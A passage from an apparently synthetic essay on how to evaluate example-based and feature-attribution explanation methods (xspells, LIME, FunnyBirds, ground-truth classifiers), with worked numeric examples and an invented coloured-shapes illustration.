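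2. Run xspells on x and keep all 200 neighbours, not just the ten sentences it would display.
3. Have people or a classifier mark the four aspects in every neighbour.
4. Keep the set S of neighbours with positive service whose other three aspects match those of x.
5. Query b for its probabilities on each text s in S, and average the differences:

   estimate = (1/|S|) · Σ [b(s) − b(x)], summed over all s in S.

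6. Compare the estimate with b(x′) − b(x), where x′ is the human edit, using the three distances.

For the lobster review, suppose S contains eight sentences and b's average probabilities for them are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.65. The estimate is (−0.10, −0.05, +0.15). Its L2 distance from the measured effect is 0.25, slightly worse than the pizza review's.

The third step may fail before any scoring begins. Abraham and colleagues report that a BERT classifier recognises the aspects in real reviews well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. But nobody could say with confidence whether a sentence like "It has ever under trash without to a familiar" criticises the service. If the sentences contain too little information about the aspects, the estimate will mostly reflect the aspect classifier's mistakes.

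There may also be too few sentences left after the fourth step. Four aspects with three values each have 81 combinations. If 200 neighbours were spread evenly over them, each combination would have about 2.5 neighbours, and ten displayed sentences would have an 88 per cent chance of including none with the wanted combination. Allowing a mismatch in another aspect would leave more sentences, but each would be a poorer match.

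Using the full neighbourhood also matters because xspells chooses the sentences it displays by their label, so the proportion of each label in the display carries no information about b. Suppose that 12 neighbours have bad food but otherwise match x, and that b still labels nine of them positive. The label then flips in a quarter of the cases, but a display with equal numbers of exemplars and counter-exemplars would make the label appear to flip in half of them, for this change and for any other.

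Even a perfect set of examples would miss effects that don't change the label. In the invented figures, the friendly waiter raises the probability of "positive" from 0.50 to 0.85. Because b already labelled the review positive, sentences with friendly waiters will be among the exemplars, alongside sentences in which nothing relevant has changed. The fifth step recovers the difference from b's probabilities, which xspells never shows. The converted score would therefore measure the combination of the generator, the aspect classifier and the averaging, not what someone could learn from reading ten sentences.

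A fair test would compare Approx with a random choice of real reviews, using the same number of texts for each. Ten random reviews did surprisingly well in Gat and colleagues' experiments. If the neighbours from xspells did no better than random reviews, generating them would have no benefit for this purpose.

CEBaB's pairs could also test xspells more directly, without anyone having to mark aspects in garbled sentences. Encoding the human edit x′ and following it down xspells's decision tree gives a prediction of b(x′). LIME's linear model can also make a prediction for x′, so the edits would allow the two methods to be compared on the same texts, which the published fidelity scores do not. This would test the tree but not the examples. Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test is better suited to the examples. CEBaB's human edits would be the altered inputs, and either people or a language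 model would predict the classifier's output on them.

None of these conversions would give xspells a higher score for revealing something the editors had not thought of. Suppose b has learned to give high ratings to any review that mentions the restaurant Shorebreak, as the film-review classifier did with "spielberg". A set of exemplars full of that name would be an excellent explanation, but it would not raise the score on CEBaB, because the restaurant's name is not one of the four aspects and the editors wrote no pair of reviews to differ in it. Testing whether an explainer can find such a fault requires a classifier in which someone has planted it.

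## Images and classifiers built so that the right explanation is known

Researchers can also decide in advance what a classifier relies on, either by writing its rule themselves or by building its training data from a few factors they control. They then know the right explanation, though they are not testing on real reviews or photographs.

### Classifiers written by hand

In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2021) generates the classifiers. Guidotti, who also co-wrote the papers on ABELE and xspells, objects to fidelity because an explanation can give the same labels as the black box for different reasons. Suppose the black box b grants a loan to anyone who earns more than 30,000, and in the neighbourhood of one applicant exactly these people own a car. A surrogate that grants loans to car owners then has a fidelity of 1, but its reason is wrong.

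His method generates transparent classifiers, so the reason for each decision is known. The explainer has to treat the classifier as a black box, and the test compares its explanation with the true reason. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe these classifiers as systems of rules and note that they can test only model-agnostic explainers, because they contain no trained network to inspect. This restriction would not exclude ABELE or xspells. In *Evaluation of Local Model-Agnostic Explanations Using Ground Truth*, Akhavan Rahnama, Butepage and colleagues (2021) take the correct explanation from the log-odds terms that a transparent model adds up to reach a label.

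The tutorial *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, from the Python toolbox teex, shows a version of Guidotti's method for tables of numbers ("g.t." stands for ground truth). The toolbox creates a random formula, uses it as the classifier, and calculates its derivative with respect to each feature near the row to be explained. It then scales each feature's derivatives to between −1 and 1 and uses them as the reference weights.

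Because of this scaling, a row's reference weights can depend on an arbitrary choice of how many other rows are explained at the same time. In the tutorial, the fourth feature of one row has a reference weight of −0.30 when the toolbox scales it with the full set of 100 rows, −1 when it scales it with the first ten, and 1 when it explains the row alone, although the classifier is the same each time. An explainer that gave this feature a negative weight would be right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

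Descriptions of Guidotti's method by teex and later researchers mention feature weights and image regions as reference answers, but not exemplars or counter-exemplars.

### Why controlling the data is not enough

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, note that Guidotti's images involve a single pattern, so they can only test whether an explanation points to the right place. Their own images contain several shapes, such as circles, squares and crosses, and a formula sets the labels. In the version for classification, the label is 1 if

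1 · (number of the first shape) − 0.5 · (number of the second shape) ≥ 0,

and 0 otherwise. They train a neural network on 50,000 such images and treat the weights 1 and 0.5 as the correct explanation of the network, arguing that a network that reproduces the formula must have learned its weights.

This doesn't follow, because a network could be perfectly accurate by checking whether each shape is present, without counting. Each image in the collection contains at most two of each shape, so the label is 0 only when the first shape is missing and the second is present. Using the weights 1 and 0.1 would not change any image's label.

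To confirm that their reference answers were correct, the researchers compared them with explanations from LIME, which they chose partly because it was widely used and tested. But the reference answers are meant to test methods like LIME, and they are less needed if LIME is already reliable enough to check them. Changing one factor at a time and measuring the trained classifier's response is a better way to find out what it relies on.

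### Removing parts from birds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, do this with computer-drawn birds. They designed four beaks, three kinds of eyes, four kinds of feet, nine tails and six kinds of wings, which can be combined in 2,592 ways, and picked 50 combinations at random as species. The classifier b is trained to name the species on 50,000 images with varying backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints, and tested on another 500.

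To measure how much the classifier b relies on a bird's beak, a program redraws the scene without the beak and records how far b's score for the species falls. In a photograph, someone would have to paint over the beak, and b might respond to the painted patch because its training images contained none. A missing beak could be unfamiliar in the same way, so Hesse and colleagues also remove up to five random parts from the birds in half of the training images. A bird with missing parts may fit several species, so during training every species that has all the remaining parts counts as equally correct.

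Explanations come in different forms, so Hesse and colleagues first convert each one into a list of important parts and, where possible, a weight for each part. For a saliency map, the weight of the beak is the sum of the map's values over the beak. They then score three properties, each from 0 to 1:

- Completeness combines four tests. The listed parts should include a set that is enough to identify the species. b should keep its label when only the listed parts remain, and change it when they are removed. The list should also leave out parts and background objects whose removal lowers b's score by less than 5 per cent.
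- Correctness compares the ranking of the parts by weight with their ranking by the measured drop in b's score. If ρ is the rank correlation, the score is the average of ½ + ½ρ, so an unrelated ranking gets about 0.5.
- Contrastivity uses two other species that each share two different parts with the bird. An explanation of why b might name one of these species should give more weight to the two parts that the species shares with the bird.

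Suppose removing the beak, tail, wings, feet and eyes lowers b's score by 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 points. An explanation that ranks the tail above the beak but ranks the other parts correctly gets ρ = 0.9 and a correctness of 0.95.

Removing one part at a time can miss the importance of parts that substitute for each other. If b recognises a species by either its beak or its tail, removing just one of them changes little, so both seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this test assumes a simplified model that processes each part individually.

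They tested 24 combinations of explanation methods and classifiers. The table shows a selection:

| Method | Classifier | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
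| Integrated gradients | VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LIME | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The BagNet classifier scores small patches of an image separately and combines the scores linearly, so a map of those scores is close to its actual calculation. Correctness was the weakest property overall, and even the best result, 0.79, corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58.

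LIME has two zeros because Hesse and colleagues convert its output into a map that marks each pixel as important or unimportant, which leaves no weights to score. LIME does calculate a weight for each region, so a conversion that kept those weights would have given it a different mean. Hesse and colleagues admit that there may be no single correct way to convert an explanation and that different types of explanation should be compared with caution.

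Two of the methods tested explain with examples. One of them, ProtoPNet, classifies an image by comparing its patches with patches from training images, and it did badly. Its correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so it tended to give more weight to parts that mattered less. Of 1,000 patches, only 51 per cent touched the same part of the bird as the training patch they were supposed to resemble, and 26.3 per cent touched no part at all.

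The other method, counterfactual visual explanations, takes images of two species and swaps pieces of b's internal features between them, choosing the swaps that push b's output most strongly towards the other species. Hesse and colleagues counted the swaps that exchanged different parts of the birds, such as the area around an eye for a piece of neck. They found an average of 1.65 when the birds were shown from the same viewpoint and differed in one part, and 2.75 when they differed in about four. They conclude that many of the swaps are meaningless to people, which may be true. But the count measures how sensible an explanation looks rather than whether it is correct, because if exchanging an eye for a neck does change b's output, the swap is a correct, if strange, fact about b.

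### Silhouettes, curves and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, this time including Guidotti, later extended this approach to other kinds of data. The reference weight of a component is again the drop in b's score when they remove or change it, and the interventions are meant to produce only inputs of a kind that b has learned from:

- For black-and-white images, they turn the birds into white silhouettes and remove a part by making its pixels black. Some species differed only in colour, which left 47.
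- For time series, they follow the outline of a silhouette and record the distance of each point from the bird's centre, which gives a curve of up to 1,251 values. To remove a wing, they delete it from the picture and calculate the curve again around the same centre.
- For tables, each row has three numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. They lower one number by one step, so the result is another valid row.

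The tables show why the weights in a formula can be the wrong reference for a single decision. A row gets the label 1 if

0.5 · sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 · sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 · sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

The first number, x₁, has the largest weight, but when it is close to 1, the sine curve is almost flat, so lowering x₁ by 0.01 barely changes the output. In such a row, the other two numbers can matter more.

The silhouettes may still contain artefacts. If an eye lies in front of the head, making its pixels black leaves a hole in the head that a bird drawn without eyes would not have. Unless the training silhouettes had the same holes, b might respond to the hole.

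The main measure is similarity. The reference weights and the explanation's weights are each scaled to add up to 1, and the similarity is the sum of the smaller of the two weights for each component. A perfect explanation scores 1. If the reference is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the explanation is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the similarity is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
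| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a blank input, RISE averages b's output over random masks, and KernelSHAP divides b's output among the features. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method consistently matches the ground truth across all kinds of data.

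The plain gradient's near-perfect score on tables is weak evidence of its quality. A gradient is the change in b's score for a tiny change in a feature, and the reference is the change for a step of 0.01, so the two are almost the same quantity. If the intervention had set a feature to 0, the gradient would probably have scored lower. A ground truth obtained by intervention therefore depends on the size of the intervention, which favors methods that use a similar size.

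On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity but the best score, 0.93, on a second measure, which tests how well an explanation separates relevant from irrelevant pixels. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME first divides the image into regions, which helps it separate the bird from the background, but it still doesn't identify which parts of the bird matter. LIME also came last on tables, which is a further reason to doubt its use in 2023 as a check on reference answers.

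LORE, the method that ABELE and xspells build on, came second on tabular data. But the benchmark scored feature weights derived from LORE's decision tree and ignored its counterfactual rules. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write that suitable measures could extend the framework to other forms of explanation.

### Why these scores do not fit counter-exemplars

Someone could try to score counter-exemplars on FunnyBirds by treating the parts that differ from the original bird as the important ones. Suppose b recognises a species by its beak and tail together. A counter-exemplar that changes only the beak is about as good as a counter-exemplar can be. But the beak is only one of the two parts needed to identify the species, so the counter-exemplar gets half marks on a test of whether those parts are listed. It also fails the test of keeping only the listed parts, because b doesn't recognise the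 species from the beak alone. A counter-exemplar that replaces all five parts would pass both tests, although it doesn't show a reader which parts mattered.

Counter-exemplars are harder to check against a reference answer than weights, which have only one right answer, because an image can have many correct counter-exemplars. A counter-exemplar with a new tail and the old beak would be as correct as the one with the new beak. A FunnyBird has 21 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one part, and every neighbour that b labels differently from the original is a correct counter-exemplar with a minimal change. A benchmark that stored only one of them as the reference answer would mark the others wrong.

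DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, writes on its website that a dataset can test the fidelity of explanations only if the way it was generated determines a unique rationale. This condition can hold for counter-exemplars, because the rationale is the set of factors that b uses, and that set can be unique even when thousands of pictures illustrate it. A test of example-based explanations should therefore check whether a set of examples points to the right factors, without requiring any particular picture.

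### An illustration with coloured shapes

In this invented example, each image shows one shape, which is red or blue, a circle or a square, small or large, and on the left or right, so there are 16 possible images. The classifier b labels an image "yes" if the shape is red and "no" if it is blue, regardless of its other features. The image to be explained, x, is a small red circle on the left. Seven other images get the same label and could be exemplars, and eight get the other label and could be counter-exemplars.

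The score for a set of examples follows from what a reader can conclude by comparing them with x:

1. If an exemplar changes a factor, the label stayed the same anyway, so the reader can rule that factor out.
2. If a counter-exemplar changes a factor and no exemplar rules it out, it remains a suspect.
3. The set passes if colour is the only suspect.
4. A second score counts how many of the three unused factors the exemplars rule out.

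Here are four possible sets:

| Set | Exemplars | Counter-exemplar | Suspects | Unused factors ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large red circle, left; small red square, right | Small blue circle, left | Colour | 3 of 3 |
| B | Large red square, right | Large blue square, right | Colour | 3 of 3 |
| C | Small red circle, right | Small blue square, left | Colour, shape | 1 of 3 |
| D | x itself | Small blue circle, left | Colour | 0 of 3 |

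All the labels are correct, so checking them can't distinguish these sets. Sets A and B both get full marks, though they share no images. The counter-exemplar in B differs from x in every factor, so a measure of closeness to x would give it the worst possible score. But it differs from the exemplar beside it only in colour. Exemplars and counter-exemplars therefore need to be scored together.

Set C fails because a reader can't tell whether b responded to the colour or the shape. Set D isolates colour but shows nothing about the other factors. Returning x as its own exemplar would give a perfect result on the nearest-neighbour test for xspells, but its second score here would be zero.

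A saliency map could mark the whole circle as important both for this classifier, which relies on colour, and for one that distinguishes circles from squares. Both maps would match a reference explanation that records only location. Counter-exemplars can show the difference, because they change the circle's colour for the first classifier and its shape for the second.

The seven exemplars and eight counter-exemplars form 56 possible pairs, of which 26, or 46 per cent, isolate colour. An explainer that isolated colour half the time would hardly be better than one that picked pairs at random. Only 8 pairs, or 14 per cent, also rule out all three unused factors.

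The scoring also assumes that factors act separately. Suppose another classifier labels red shapes "yes" unless they are both large and square. The exemplars in set A include a large circle and a small square, which both keep the label, so a reader would wrongly rule out size and shape. For classifiers like this, both the exemplars and the scoring would have to cover the combination. Adding more colours would cause a similar problem. If x were blue, a green exemplar would also be labelled "no", and a reader might conclude that colour doesn't matter.

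### Whether results on toy data carry over

An explainer that does well on coloured shapes or drawn birds may fail on photographs, where nobody can list the factors and the factors often vary together. This is a particular concern for ABELE because an autoencoder with four latent numbers might represent all four factors of the coloured shapes almost perfectly, but the one for CIFAR-10 did much worse on new photographs than on its training images. Good results on shapes might therefore only show that the autoencoder had an easy task.

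The classifiers may be unusual too. Those in FunnyBirds were trained on images of birds with missing parts, which encouraged them to use whatever parts remained. A classifier trained only on complete birds might have relied on the tail alone. The training makes it fair to test the classifiers by removing parts, but it also changes the behaviour that the explainers have to explain.

Hesse and colleagues concede that their images don't reflect all the challenges of the real world, but they offer some evidence that the results carry over. They tried real backgrounds and textured parts, which hardly affected the scores because the classifiers learned to ignore them. Their finding that ProtoPNet's patches often don't look alike also agrees with a study in which people judged its explanations. The support is modest because the more realistic birds presumably still had the same five parts, and the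 agreement with people's judgments concerns only one method.

A better reply, given in the study that tested counterfactual images on Two4Two's abstract figures, is that a method which fails on simple images will probably fail on natural ones too. By this reasoning, toy data can rule out a method but can't show that it works on other images.

Rankings are even less likely to carry over, since they already change within FunnyBirds. Grad-CAM's mean score is 0.86 for one classifier and 0.66 for another, although both identify at least 98 per cent of the birds correctly. Chance differences in training probably don't explain this gap. When Hesse and colleagues retrained classifiers and tested two other explanation methods on them, the mean scores changed by at most 0.04.

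Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recommend using synthetic tests alongside evaluation on real data, and suggest combining the two. One way is to plant a known feature in real data, as Ross and colleagues did with a fixed phrase in a reading test. The texts remain realistic, and an explainer should reveal the phrase whenever b relies on it. However, b will also use features that nobody planted, and if a set of exemplars points to one of those, the planted phrase can't be used to check whether the set is right.
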